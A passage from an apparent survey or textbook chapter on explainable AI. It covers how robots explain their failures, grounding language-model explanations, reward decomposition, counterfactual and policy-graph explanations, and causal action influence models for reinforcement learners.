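When a robot fails, a person often has to help, so the explanation should also make clear what they can do. Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, tested what such an explanation needs to contain. They simulated a robot that had to carry an object, such as a milk carton, from a dining table to a kitchen counter. It failed for one of six reasons, each with its own remedy.

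Seventy people tried to identify the cause and the remedy, first for six failures without any explanation and then for twelve more. For these twelve, each person saw one type of explanation or none. If the object was hidden, the explanations were roughly as follows:

| Content | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Failed action | The robot couldn't find the object. |
| Failed action and context | The robot couldn't find the object because it was hidden from view. |
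| Failed action and last completed action | The robot finished scanning but couldn't find the object. |
| All three | The robot finished scanning but couldn't find the object because it was hidden from view. |

Explanations with context helped people identify the cause more than no explanation or explanations without context did. They also helped people find the remedy, compared with no explanation. Das and colleagues recommend including all three elements, a combination that was especially helpful for faults inside the robot that people couldn't see. But the significant results for adding the last completed action came from comparisons with no explanation, so they don't show that it helps once the explanation includes context.

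Das and colleagues then trained a neural network to write the full explanation from data about the robot's state. They trained it on failures in the kitchen and tested it on failures in a simulated office, where it produced exactly the right sentence 81.81% of the time on average. It sometimes confused an object that was too far away with one that was too close to others, which could lead a person to try the wrong remedy.

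In a second study, with 41 people, the network's explanations were about as helpful as hand-written ones. This result may overstate how well the method works in a new place, because the researchers trained ten versions and chose the one that did best on the office failures.

The network could identify only the six causes it had learned. For other failures, the robot first has to find the cause. Marfil and colleagues describe methods that use Bayesian networks, which represent how likely different causes are to produce an effect. They also suggest that a robot could recreate the situation in a simulator to find out what caused its sensor errors.

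Failures can also recur. *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023) examines whether the robot should then keep giving the same amount of detail or start with more and reduce it. Wang and colleagues' table takes the second approach to an extreme, because the robot explains a surprising step only once. This might be fine for a robot's odd habit, but someone who has forgotten how to free a stuck gripper needs to hear the instructions again.

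### When the robot is wrong about the world

A robot may fail because one of its beliefs is false. It might refuse to open a microwave because it believes that the door is already open. If it explains this, the person can see the mistake and correct it. The wheelchair-mounted robot arm in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* looks for the source of such a disagreement in four steps:

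1. It checks whether it knows this kind of object at all.
2. It checks whether it could in fact perform the action now. If so, it tells the person that the action is possible.
3. It checks whether it has located the object in the room.
4. It looks for a condition that blocks the action. If it finds none, it says that it hasn't learned to do this.

The person can accept the explanation or object to it, for instance by saying that the microwave is closed. If the person objects, the robot changes its record. If it can't see an object that the person can, it may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view. This makes recovery easier, but the person could be wrong, and a robot that accepts a correction without checking it may act on a false belief. Before an action that could hurt someone, it would be safer for the robot to check again with its sensors.

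A clear request from the robot may not be enough for an inexperienced helper. In *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026), people acted on requests for help written by other people or by language models. With the model-written requests, novices did worse than experts in every task. The gap was 11.4 percentage points when they operated a robot remotely and 21.4 when they retrieved an object, a task in which novices succeeded 41.4% of the time.

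In the remote operation task, novices succeeded about 61% of the time with the models' requests and about 52% of the time with requests written by people. These results come from separate sets of trials, so differences between the participants could account for some of the gap.

### Language models and invented reasons

Many recent systems use a language model to phrase a robot's explanations. The model can answer questions that no programmer foresaw, but it may also invent reasons, as Wachowiak and colleagues warned. The usual safeguard is grounding, or basing the answer on the robot's own records. How well this works depends on which records the model receives and how much it has to infer.

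In *HEXAR*, Love, Gebellí and colleagues (2026) tested this on a home robot with five modules, including one for planning and one for navigation. Each module had its own explainer, which used a language model, a fixed template or a causal model. When someone asked a question, the system first checked whether a module had failed and, if so, used that module's explainer. Otherwise, a language model chose the explainer that best fitted the question.

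The researchers compared this design with two alternatives. One ran all five explainers and had a language model merge their answers. The other gave a single language model all the logs and parameter values. Each version answered 180 questions about situations with a known cause:

| | One chosen explainer | All explainers merged | One model with all the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named the real cause | 97% | 92% | 73% |
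| Included a false statement | 7% | 32% | 28% |
| Average time | 1.7 seconds | 10.1 seconds | 7.9 seconds |

In one test, the robot couldn't bring a coffee because it was plugged into its charger, which disables navigation. The version with one explainer gave only this reason. The merged version also gave it, but falsely added that the robot's plan was wrong because it left out a trip to the kitchen. Such errors mostly came from the planning explainer, a language model that reported faults in plans that had none. The model that merged the answers then repeated them.

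The model that received all the right records still made a false statement in more than a quarter of its answers, so access to them is not enough. It also helps to give the model only information relevant to the question, and to use a more reliable method for the diagnosis where one exists. For example, the causal model was clearly better than the single language model at explaining why the robot had failed to get help from a person.

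If the system uses only one explainer, it can miss a failure with causes in two modules. It also has to choose the right explainer. It chose wrongly once, when it sent the navigation explainer a question about a step that the planner had left out. The robot replied that it didn't have enough information, which was better than inventing a reason.

Three of the researchers rated the answers without knowing which system produced them, but no users took part. All the versions used a small language model that can run on a home computer, so a stronger model might make fewer mistakes.

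### Keeping the facts while changing the words

A stricter approach is to decide on the facts first and have the language model only reword them. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues, 2026) takes the facts from an ontology, a formal description of types of things and how they are related. A robot and a person inspected computer parts together 18 times. For each pair of runs, a program used the ontology to compare the number of tasks, the time taken, and how often the robot was unsure and needed the person to check.

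The program's own text is accurate but hard to read, with phrases such as "is cheaper plan than and is shorter plan than". The language model rewrites this to say that one plan is cheaper and shorter than the other. At the highest level of detail, it cut the average text from 1,789 words to 132 and raised a standard readability score from 48 to 85.

To check that the rewritten text kept the original meaning, the researchers compared the words in the two texts. The similarity score was 0.79 out of 1 at this level of detail. However, the measure ignores word order, so "Plan X is cheaper than Plan Y" and "Plan Y is cheaper than Plan X" would count as identical. It would be better to extract each claim from the rewritten text and check it against the ontology. The researchers didn't test the explanations on users.

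In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots*, Young, Lian and colleagues (2026) tested their explanations on a four-legged robot that guides blind people. A language model receives a list of the obstacles the robot has detected and, in some versions, the robot's planned route. It produces a message of at most eight words, such as "Chair on left, moving right".

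Twelve people followed the robot along a hallway. Two were blind or visually impaired, and the other ten wore eye masks. They tried three versions and rated each from 1 to 5:

| Information in the messages | Time between messages | Satisfaction | 
|---|---|---|
| Obstacles | 3 seconds | 3.30 |
| Obstacles and route | 3 seconds | 3.74 |
| Obstacles and route, with a longer record of obstacles | 2 seconds | 3.26 |

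Only the difference between the two versions with route information was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. This suggests the robot spoke too often in the last version, but that version also used more camera images, so frequency may not fully explain the difference. The sighted participants found the frequent messages excessive, while the two blind or visually impaired participants did not report being overloaded. Tests on sighted people in eye masks may therefore be a poor guide to how often such a robot should speak.

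The two blind or visually impaired participants also said they trusted the robot because it sounded certain, and one said "it wasn't guessing". But the versions with route information sometimes announced a turn that wasn't there. A person who can't see the hallway is unlikely to notice this mistake before acting on it, so the robot should sound certain only when its position and route data are reliable.

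## How can a reinforcement learner say why it rejected another action?

A BDI agent can explain why it rejected an action by citing its beliefs and goals, and a planner can plan again with the rejected action added as a constraint. An agent that learned from reward usually has nothing comparable, because its policy doesn't record why it chose one action over another.

Agents that learn Q-values at least have a number for each action they rejected. The kitchen robot, for example, had a value of 2 for phoning the owner, which it rejected, and 3 for using the bin. The owner needs to know what these numbers stand for to use them.

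### Splitting the Q-value

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a car that swerves in a racing game. The Q-values show that the agent expected more reward from swerving than from driving straight, but not whether it was heading for the goal or avoiding an obstacle.

Designers often build a reward by adding up several types, such as points for progress and penalties for crashes, but the learner normally receives only the sum. In reward decomposition, it receives each type separately and learns a Q-value for each. The Q-value of an action is then the sum over all reward types *c*:

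Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

To explain why the agent chose the fact instead of the foil, a program subtracts the foil's Q-value from the fact's, type by type:

Δ_c = Q_c(s, fact) − Q_c(s, foil)

With the invented rewards of the kitchen robot, the result is:

| Reward type | Use the bin (fact) | Phone the owner (foil) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear counter | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Wasted milk | −2 | 0 | −2 |
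| Phone calls | 0 | −3 | +3 |
| Total | 3 | 2 | +1 |

A list of differences can get long. The reward for one agent that plays the video game Dota 2 has more than ten types. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore reduce the list to a minimal sufficient explanation, which has two parts:

1. The program adds up all the disadvantages of the fact. Here the total is 2, for the wasted milk.
2. It takes the advantages in order of size, largest first, until their sum exceeds that total. The saved phone call is worth 3, so it is enough by itself.
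3. It then looks for the disadvantages that made all of these advantages necessary. To do so, it adds up the chosen advantages except the smallest, and finds the smallest set of disadvantages that exceeds this sum. With only one advantage the sum is 0, so the wasted milk is enough.

The robot can now say that it used the bin because the penalty for a phone call outweighed the risk of wasting milk. Suppose the designer had also included two minor rewards, so that using the bin gained 1 point for saving time and lost half a point for the smell. The bin's disadvantages would then total 2.5 points, which the penalty for the phone call would still outweigh, so the explanation would stay the same. If the fact is at least as good as the foil for every reward type, the robot can say that there is no trade-off.

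This answer shows the owner the penalty for phoning, which the totals alone couldn't. But the figure for wasted milk is an average. A score of −2 could mean a certain loss of 2 points or, as here, a one-in-ten chance of losing 20, and an owner might feel very differently about the two.

### Getting the parts right

The explanation is faithful only if each part correctly predicts the reward the agent will receive. Juozapaitis and colleagues show that these predictions can be wrong in an older method that learns each part separately, because it learns each part as if the agent would go on to pursue only that type of reward.

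One test of the method used a small grid world with cliffs, a monster, gold and treasure, where reaching the treasure ends the game. The agent stopped directly below the treasure and kept walking into a wall until time ran out. The separate Q-values showed why. For every action except stepping up to the treasure, the Q-value for gold included some extra gold, because it was calculated as if the agent would later fetch that gold. The Q-value for treasure was calculated as if the agent would still collect the treasure too. The agent therefore kept putting off the treasure and got neither.

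Their own method, decomposed reward Q-learning, first finds the next action with the best total, then updates every part assuming the agent will take that action. They prove that the parts converge to the correct values if the learner keeps them in a table. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, but a simple network came very close to the correct values in the grid world.

Decomposition also revealed a problem in a simulated moon landing. Designers often add shaping rewards, small rewards for apparent progress, to help an agent learn. Near the landing pad, the agent's choices should have depended mainly on avoiding a crash, but they depended almost entirely on the shaping rewards for low speed and closeness to the pad. The agent landed safely, so its behaviour alone would not have revealed this. In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan,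 Archer and colleagues extend decomposition to actor-critic methods, in which one component chooses actions and another estimates their value. They also intend it for designers who want to know why learning has failed.

Ordinary users may find the numbers harder to use. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) had 124 people without training in AI watch an agent play a simple strategy game. Each participant saw bars for six reward types, saliency maps (which highlight the parts of the scene that most affected the agent's estimates), both, or neither. Before seeing each of 14 decisions, participants predicted what the agent would attack. At the end, they described how it made decisions.

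Only the group that saw both gave significantly better descriptions than the group that saw neither. The reward bars did show that the agent expected heavy penalties for harming its own side even when it was attacking an enemy. Eight people noticed this, all of whom had seen the bars. The agent had learned its values while still trying random actions, some of which hit its allies, and those values still reflected the accidents after the random actions stopped.

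In three of the 14 decisions, people who saw both explanations were the worst at predicting the agent's action, and people who saw neither were the best. Some of those who saw both tried to consider everything on the screen, while those who saw neither used simple rules, such as "the agent attacks the weakest enemy".

### Comparing consequences

An owner may find events easier to think about than reward points. In *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018) simulate what the agent would do and the alternative the questioner had in mind, then report how the results differ.

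Their example is an agent that crosses a grid to reach a goal while avoiding a forest, traps and a monster. Someone asks why it goes up and then right instead of going right until it reaches a wall and then up. This foil is a whole course of action, so the program has to turn it into a policy:

1. It gives a bonus to the actions that the person named, so that they beat the agent's usual choices.
2. It adds this bonus, Q_I, to the Q-values that the agent learned, Q_t. The result defines the foil policy: Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a).
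3. It simulates both policies for a set number of steps, using a model of how actions change the world.
4. It translates the states and actions into terms that a person would use, such as "next to the forest" or "in a trap".
5. It reports the consequences that occur under one policy but not the other.

The bonus shrinks with distance from the state where the question arose. Its weight at distance *d* is e^(−(d/σ)²), where the designer sets σ. The weight is 37% at a distance of σ and almost zero at 3σ, so the simulation shows the same agent taking a temporary detour and gradually returning to its own policy. As printed, the formula for the bonus subtracts the two rewards in the wrong order, which would discourage any foil with a lower immediate reward than the agent's own choice, so an implementation needs to reverse them.

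For the kitchen robot, the comparison would show that the counter ends up clear either way, and that phoning also interrupts the owner at work. But it could easily leave out the only argument against the bin, which reward decomposition includes: the robot might waste milk that the owner wanted. To get a single path from a model with chance events, van der Waa and colleagues suggest taking the most likely result at each step. Nine times out of ten the owner doesn't want the old milk, so the simulated robot would never throw away milk that the owner wanted. Simulating all the possible paths with their probabilities would avoid this, but would also give the person more to read.

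In a pilot survey, 82 people compared sample explanations for the grid world and chose the ones they found most helpful for understanding the agent. They tended to prefer explanations of the agent's strategy to explanations of a single action, and they wanted plenty of information. The researchers note that the best next step in this simple grid was mostly obvious, so explaining it may have seemed pointless. The survey didn't test how well people understood the agent.

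### Watching the rejected action

Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, use video to show the outcomes of the agent's preferred action and its second-best action instead of describing them. Their method, COViz, forces the agent to take the second-best action, lets it follow its normal policy for a few more steps, and records what happens. It then returns to the original state and continues with the action the agent preferred. The person sees both versions together, with a red rectangle marking the car that took the second-best action.

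The program can do this for every state the agent visits, so it needs a way to choose the most informative ones. It compares V, the total future reward the agent expects from a state, at the end of the two paths:

importance = |V(end of the agent's path) − V(end of the alternative path)|

Amitai and colleagues tested the method with three agents that drove on a simulated highway. Each had learned from different rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane. Participants watched four scenes per agent and then judged which of two rewards the agent prioritized, a form of goal identification. In the first study, 115 people each saw one type of explanation. In the second, 49 people saw all three types, each with a different agent.

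| What people saw | Correct answers, first study | Correct answers, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes without an explanation | 31% | Not tested |
| The two outcomes | 42% | 40% |
| Reward decomposition | 45% | 48% |
| Both explanations | 64% | 63% |

The combination did significantly better than either explanation alone in both studies. Participants always saw the combination last in the second study, so practice may have helped there, but it can't explain the result in the first. The bars show which rewards the agent expected, and the video shows what it had to do to get them, so it makes sense that people could use both.

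People who saw only one explanation answered correctly slightly less than half the time. That is worse than guessing between two answers, so the paper's description of these scores as better than random can be right only if the survey offered other answers as well.

Participants also had little sense of what had helped them. In the second study, they did best with the combination, but 53% ranked it last and 57% ranked the video alone as their favourite. This is a reason to be careful with the many studies that measure only what people like, including the survey by van der Waa and colleagues.

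COViz changes only one action, and the agent can often undo it. A car forced to change lanes against its policy may change back, so the two videos look almost the same. Amitai and colleagues suggest forcing a series of actions instead. The second-best action may also not be the alternative the viewer had in mind. COViz could use an action the viewer chose, but the studies didn't test this.

### Questions in ordinary language

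*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to turn ordinary questions into simulations, because people don't usually phrase a foil as a numbered action or a bonus on certain Q-values. One model picks a tool for the question, a second writes any code the tool needs, a third checks that the code does what the user asked, a fourth works out how to fix errors, and a fifth explains the results.

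The researchers tried the system on an agent that controls two pumps to keep the water in a set of connected tanks at the right level. An operator can ask about three kinds of foil:

- **Another action:** "Why not use a lower voltage from now until the level settles?" The simulation holds the alternative for the whole period, so the agent can't undo it at the next step.
- **Another manner:** "What if you had been more cautious?" The program smooths the voltages that the agent used.
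- **Another policy:** "Why not just switch the pump on and off?" The system writes a program for the simple controller and runs it.

For the second kind, the new voltage at each step depends on the previous one and on what the agent did:

new voltage = previous new voltage + α × (agent's voltage − previous new voltage)

Suppose the previous adjusted voltage was 4 and the agent then raised the voltage to 6. A cautious version with α at 0.5 goes only to 5, while an aggressive version with α at 1.5 goes to 7. The language model chooses α from the wording of the question. A real cautious controller would also react to the new water levels, so a smoothed copy of the agent's actions doesn't exactly match what it would do.

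The system can also split the expected reward into types for an agent that learned only from the total. A language model rewrites the reward program to return each type separately, and a simulation adds up the rewards of each type. This avoids retraining, but it shows what the policy earns in the simulator, not what the agent expected to earn. For the agent stuck below the treasure, the simulation would show no gold and would not reveal the false expectation that kept the agent there.

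With the language model GPT-4.1, the system matched questions to the right tool 96.7% of the time. This is useful because someone new to these methods wouldn't know which one to use, but the figure doesn't measure how often the final explanation was correct. The system also depends on a simulator. If the simulator models the tanks incorrectly, the operator will get a fluent explanation that doesn't match the real tanks.

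### A nearby situation with a different choice

All these comparisons keep the situation the same and change the agent's action. A counterfactual state is instead a similar situation in which the agent, following its usual policy, would have acted differently. For the kitchen robot, it might be the same kitchen with the owner at home, where the robot would have asked about the milk.

A simulation of the phone call shows the owner what the call would have led to, while a counterfactual state shows circumstances in which the robot would have asked. The counterfactual state can be more useful to someone who wants the robot to behave differently next time, provided they can change those circumstances.

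Counterfactual states can also reveal what an agent ignores. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) includes an agent for the game Space Invaders that can't see its own laser cannon. Two methods generated pictures of situations in which this agent would do the complete opposite, and neither method moved the cannon. A viewer who expected the cannon's position to matter might realise from this that something was wrong.

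Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, compared four ways to produce such states for an agent that moves bicycles between five hire stations. One was a version of GANterfactual-RL, which trains a neural network on records of the agent's behaviour. The network learns to alter a state so that it looks like those in which the agent chose a different action. The other three were versions of RACCER, which searches for states that the agent could actually reach. One version searches forward from the present, and another goes back a few steps and looks for what would have had to happen differently.

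| Method | Training beforehand | Time per explanation | Plausible states |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | More than half a day | Under a millisecond | 82% |
| RACCER, tree search | None | 191 seconds | 100% |
| RACCER, looking ahead | None | 35 seconds | 100% |
| RACCER, going back | None | 71 seconds | 100% |

All four methods found a counterfactual for 99% of the 100 states tested. A counterfactual state counted as plausible if it obeyed a few basic rules, for example that a station can't hold more bicycles than it has room for. Nearly a fifth of the counterfactual states from the neural network broke these rules. An operator would learn little from hearing that the agent would have acted differently if a station had held an impossible number of bicycles.

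The test accepted any change of action. Each action consists of a source, a destination and a number of bicycles, so a state in which the agent moved four bicycles instead of five would count. Someone who asks why the agent didn't send bicycles to another station needs a state in which it would have done so, and such states are probably harder to find. The measures also don't show whether the explanations would help an operator understand the agent.

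### Explaining a habit

Sometimes a pattern of actions needs explaining, rather than a single action. In *BXRL*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) imagine a music service that plays "The Final Countdown" for one request in ten. The song may be a reasonable choice each time, but the operators want to know why the service plays it so often.

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain a single action, a sequence of events or the whole policy. Rachum and colleagues argue that a habit falls between a single action and the whole policy. An explanation of one action may depend on details of that occasion, while an explanation of the whole policy includes much that is unrelated to the habit.

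They define a behaviour as a measure *m* that assigns a number to a policy, with a higher number meaning that the policy shows the behaviour more strongly. The measure can be contrastive. For an observation *o*, a fact *P* and a foil *Q*, it is the difference in their probabilities:

m(π) = π(P | o) − π(Q | o)

We could measure how strongly the kitchen robot favours the bin over the phone by subtracting the probability that it phones from the probability that it uses the bin, then averaging the difference over many situations with an old carton and an absent owner. If the robot uses the bin 90% of the time and phones 10% of the time, the measure is 0.8. Explaining why it keeps throwing things away without asking then means explaining why this number is so high.

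Measuring the behaviour as a number lets researchers look for its explanation in the agent's training. An existing method called data attribution estimates how much each training experience pushed the policy towards a given action. Rachum and colleagues propose applying it to the behaviour measure instead, which might show that the habit came from a few early phone calls that went badly. The method covers only one round of training at a time, so it would miss an experience that mattered because it led to others later.

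The researchers haven't yet built this or any other method that explains behaviours, but they have measured one behaviour in a simulated car, using six scenes in which a particular move leads to a crash within two steps. During training, the car first learned to slow down and keep right. Later it learned to drive faster and crashed more often. The researchers say this happened because the extra points for speed outweighed the penalties for the additional crashes.

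A measure's accuracy also depends on the scenes used to define it. If someone defines overtaking by what a car does 20 metres behind another, the measure may miss a car that waits until it is 10 metres away to overtake.

Contrast may also help less with whole policies than with single actions. A user study in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) compared complete descriptions of a policy with descriptions of how it differs from one that people already knew. The complete descriptions generally worked better when they were the same length as the contrastive ones or shorter, and no worse when they were longer. Readers of a contrastive description have to keep the other policy in mind, and that effort may cancel out the benefit of a shorter text.

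### Inferring goals from behaviour

Someone outside the company that built an agent may have no access to its rewards, its Q-values or a simulator. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues use only a record of what the agent did. They describe each situation with a few simple facts, such as "holding soup" or "the pot is empty", and count how often each action and each new situation followed. From these counts they build a policy graph, in which each point is a situation and each link is labelled with the probability of an action and the situation that follows.

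The observer then proposes desires that the agent might have. A desire consists of a set of situations and the action that would fulfil it there. For example, an agent fulfils the desire to serve soup when it is at the serving counter with soup in its hands and delivers the soup. The strength of an intention in situation *s*, written I_d(s), is the probability that the agent will go on to fulfil desire *d*.

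Suppose an agent with soup walks to the counter 90% of the time and, once there, delivers the soup 90% of the time. If no other move leads to a delivery, its intention to serve soup is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 before it walks and 0.9 once it arrives. The program can then explain that the agent walked to the counter because it intends to serve soup and walking there raised the chance from 81% to 90%.

The observer also sets a commitment threshold, below which the program doesn't attribute an intention. With a low threshold, the program explains more of the behaviour but is wrong more often. The researchers tested the method on pairs of agents that cook and serve onion soup together in a game called Overcooked. With the threshold at 0.5, the program attributed an intention to one agent 77% of the time, and the agent fulfilled these intentions 91% of the time. In another kitchen, the program attributed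 an intention to the agents that specialised in serving only about 15% of the time.

Periods when an agent has no apparent intention can also be informative. In one run, such a period lasted about 80 steps. Both pots were full of soup and the agent needed a plate to serve any, but for a long time its partner put onions on the counter between them instead of plates.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues defend attributing desires to such an agent on practical grounds. People attribute intentions all the time and find it useful, they argue, so it is better to do it with figures that someone can check. These figures protect against wishful thinking, because the observer has to give up a proposed desire if the agent hardly ever performs the action that would fulfil it.

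But successful prediction isn't enough to show that the agent has a goal. The researchers also tested an agent that acted completely at random. In a few situations, they attributed intentions to it that it very often fulfilled, because almost any series of moves from there would have led to the result. These situations were extremely rare, so the random agent could be recognized by the low share of time in which it had an attributed intention. A low share doesn't prove that an agent acts at random, however, because the serving agents' share was also low.

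An agent that scores well on both measures may still be pursuing something else. To an observer, a kitchen robot that reliably puts old milk in the bin seems to want a clear counter. But its rewards show that this can't explain why it threw the milk away instead of phoning, because the counter would have been clear either way. The policy graph justifies predicting that the robot will probably throw the milk away, which is enough for someone working alongside it. The record doesn't settle the causal claim that the robot did so because it wanted a clear counter.

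The same gap appears when someone asks why the agent didn't do something else. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suggest using the graph to compare what each of the two actions would contribute to the agent's intentions. This works only if the agent sometimes took the other action in that situation while the observer was recording. A well-trained agent seldom takes an action that it rates as worse, so the graph has the least data about the actions that people ask about. The researchers conclude that these questions call for a causal model of what actions do, such as the action influence model, which links each cause and effect to one of the agent's actions.

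## How can a causal model explain a reinforcement learner's actions?

An action influence model is a structural causal model that ties each causal link to one of the agent's actions. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) introduced these models to answer "why?" and "why not?" questions about agents that learn from reward without learning how their world works.

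The kitchen robot's causal model had one equation for each variable. An action influence model can have several for each variable, because how a variable changes depends on the agent's action. F_X.A is the equation for variable *X* when the agent takes action *A*. The reward variables are those with no links leading out of them, so every chain of causes ends at a reward.

### A model of a strategy game

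The main example is an agent that plays a simplified version of StarCraft II, a game in which players build a base, train an army and try to destroy their opponent. The agent can build a supply depot (which allows a larger army), build barracks (where soldiers train), train a soldier, or attack. Madumal and colleagues describe the state of the game with nine variables:

- the numbers of workers, supply depots and barracks
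- the number, health and location of the agent's own units
- the location of the enemy
- the numbers of enemy units and enemy buildings destroyed, which are the rewards

When the agent trains a soldier, for example, the number of its units changes, and the result depends on how many supply depots and barracks it has. The model therefore contains this equation:

units = F_units.train(supply depots, barracks)

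A person has to draw the links by hand before training starts. The program then learns the equations while the agent is learning to play:

1. At each step, it saves the state, the action, the reward and the next state.
2. It draws random batches from these records.
3. For each record, it updates only the equations for the action that the agent took. If the agent built a supply depot, the program updates only the equation that predicts the number of depots from the number of workers.

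Each equation is a regression, a formula fitted to data to predict one number from others. Linear regression was adequate for most of the agents the researchers tested, and fitting it for the StarCraft agent took about 0.14 seconds. The equations are only approximate, but Madumal and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because the equations have to explain particular decisions, not simulate the whole game.

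### Following the chain to a reward

To answer "Why did you build a supply depot?", the program starts with the variable that the action changes and follows the links until it reaches the rewards:

supply depots → the agent's units → enemy units and buildings destroyed

A complete explanation lists every variable on the chain with its current value. Long chains would overwhelm people, so the program normally gives a minimally complete explanation, which keeps three things:

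- the variable that the action changes directly, as the immediate reason
- the variables just before the rewards
- the rewards themselves

The researchers base this choice on psychological work that found the goal to be the most important part of explaining an action. An agent's goal is to collect reward, but a reward is only a number, so the researchers describe the goal partly through the variables that cause the reward.

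The chain for the supply depot is so short that the short explanation includes every step. Suppose instead that a delivery robot charges its battery, and the chain runs from battery charge to parcels collected, parcels sorted, parcels loaded and parcels delivered. The short explanation would mention the battery, the loaded parcels and the deliveries, but not the collecting or sorting.

### Supply depots instead of barracks

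For a "why not?" question, the program compares two chains:

1. It takes the minimally complete explanation of what the agent did, with the current values.
2. It works out the values for the alternative. Variables that come before the alternative action keep their current values, and the equations give the values of those that come after it.
3. It keeps only the variables whose values differ.

The last step applies Lipton's Difference Condition. The formula as printed seems to select the variables on which the two explanations overlap, but the description and the example both show that it should select those on which they differ.

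In the example, the agent builds a supply depot and someone asks why it didn't build barracks. At that moment it has 12 workers, 1 supply depot, 2 barracks and 22 units, and it has destroyed 10 enemy units and 7 buildings. The counterfactual is the same except that it has 3 supply depots, so the program contrasts 1 with 3. It then uses a template to produce the explanation that building a supply depot is more desirable because it gives the agent more supply depots, and that the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

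The 3 can't come from simulating the alternative as step 2 describes, because building barracks can't create two supply depots, and supply depots aren't on the chain that starts with barracks. Madumal and colleagues call it the optimal value, meaning the one at which the agent would choose barracks instead, but the example doesn't show how the equations produce it.

The sentence contains neither number and doesn't mention barracks, so it would answer "Why did you build a supply depot?" just as well. Someone who asked about barracks would learn more if told that the agent has one supply depot and wants three before it builds more barracks.

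The definition also leaves out any reward that isn't on the chain of the action the agent took. When the kitchen robot puts the carton in the bin, that chain leads to a clear counter. The penalty for phoning decided the choice, but it is on the other action's chain, so it wouldn't be among the rewards in the answer. Reward decomposition includes the penalty because the method compares both actions on every type of reward.

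### Can people predict the agent better?

Madumal and colleagues tested the explanations on 120 people, recruited online and divided into four groups of 30. Everyone watched five short clips of the agent playing. Three of the groups could choose "why?" and "why not?" questions from a menu, and saw each answer as text with a diagram. One of these groups got causal explanations, and another got a version with a more detailed graph. The third got relevant-variable explanations, an older type that says only that an action is likely to increase a certain variable. The fourth group saw a description of the scene with the clips but got no explanations.

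Participants then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. A correct prediction scored 2 points, "I don't know" scored 1 and a wrong prediction scored 0, so the maximum was 16.

| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 |
| Causal, with a more detailed graph | 10.20 |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

People given causal explanations scored significantly higher than people given relevant-variable explanations (p = 0.034) or no explanation (p = 0.006). The scores of people given the more detailed version didn't differ significantly from those of any other group.

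Answering "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so people who saw no explanations did only about half a point better. Very few people gave this answer, since the means hardly changed when the researchers scored it as 0. With that scoring, people with causal explanations got about 68% of their predictions right, compared with 56% for relevant variables and 53% for no explanation. Out of eight predictions, people with causal explanations therefore got a little more than one extra right compared with people who had no explanation.

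This improvement in understanding is real but modest, and the estimate is imprecise. The confidence interval for the advantage over relevant-variable explanations runs from 0.1 to 3.8 points. Of the six agents tested, the equations predicted the StarCraft agent's actions best, so people might gain less from causal explanations of the others.

Participants also rated the explanations from 1 to 5. Causal explanations scored significantly higher than relevant-variable ones for being complete (by 0.87), sufficiently detailed (1.01) and satisfying (0.74). Compared with no explanation, only the difference for sufficient detail was significant. People given causal explanations didn't rate their own understanding significantly higher than the other groups did, even though they predicted better.

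People's trust in the agent didn't change significantly on any of the four measures (confidence, predictability, reliability and safety). The researchers suggest that people may need more interaction with the agent before they trust it, or that the agent may not have been a trustworthy player. If it wasn't, an explanation that increased trust would have misled people.

### A good idea or the agent's reason?

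Later the same year, Madumal, Sonenberg and colleagues (2020) criticised their own method in *Distal Explanations for Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents* because its equations model the environment and not the agent's policy. The explanations therefore show why an action would be a good idea, which may not be why the agent chose it.

Suppose two agents play the same game. One builds a supply depot when its army is small, and the other picks its actions at random. A new depot has the same effect on the game whichever agent builds it, so with enough training data the equations in the two agents' causal models would be much the same. If asked why it built the depot, each agent would answer that it wanted to destroy more enemy units and buildings. That answer is false for the random agent, but nothing in its causal model would show this.

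The kitchen robot's causal model in the opening section didn't have this problem, because one of its equations described how the robot chooses. An action influence model represents actions as labels on the links, so it has no such equation.

This also explains why the first paper had to assume that the agent always does whatever has the most effect in order to predict its actions. The program used each equation to predict how much a variable would change, then predicted that the agent would take the action responsible for the largest change. This prediction was right 94.7% of the time for the StarCraft agent, but at best 56.9% for an agent that controls a two-legged walker. The walker makes continuous movements, which the model couldn't handle well.

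In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) raise another objection to tying links to actions. In a strategy game with many units, each type of unit can do only a few things. The link from attacking units to the enemy base, for example, appears whenever they attack the base. A viewer can already see this in the game and learns nothing from it about the player's strategy. They therefore drop the actions and look for links between quantities such as the number of barracks on each side.

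### Adding an imitation of the policy

In their second method, the distal explanation model, Madumal and colleagues keep the hand-drawn graph but replace the equations with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an answer. They train the tree to imitate the agent, using records of the agent's play with the state as the input and the agent's action as the correct answer. A model that imitates an agent this way is called a surrogate policy, and the technique is common. Saulières counts 34 works that imitate a learned policy in a readable form, half of them with decision trees.

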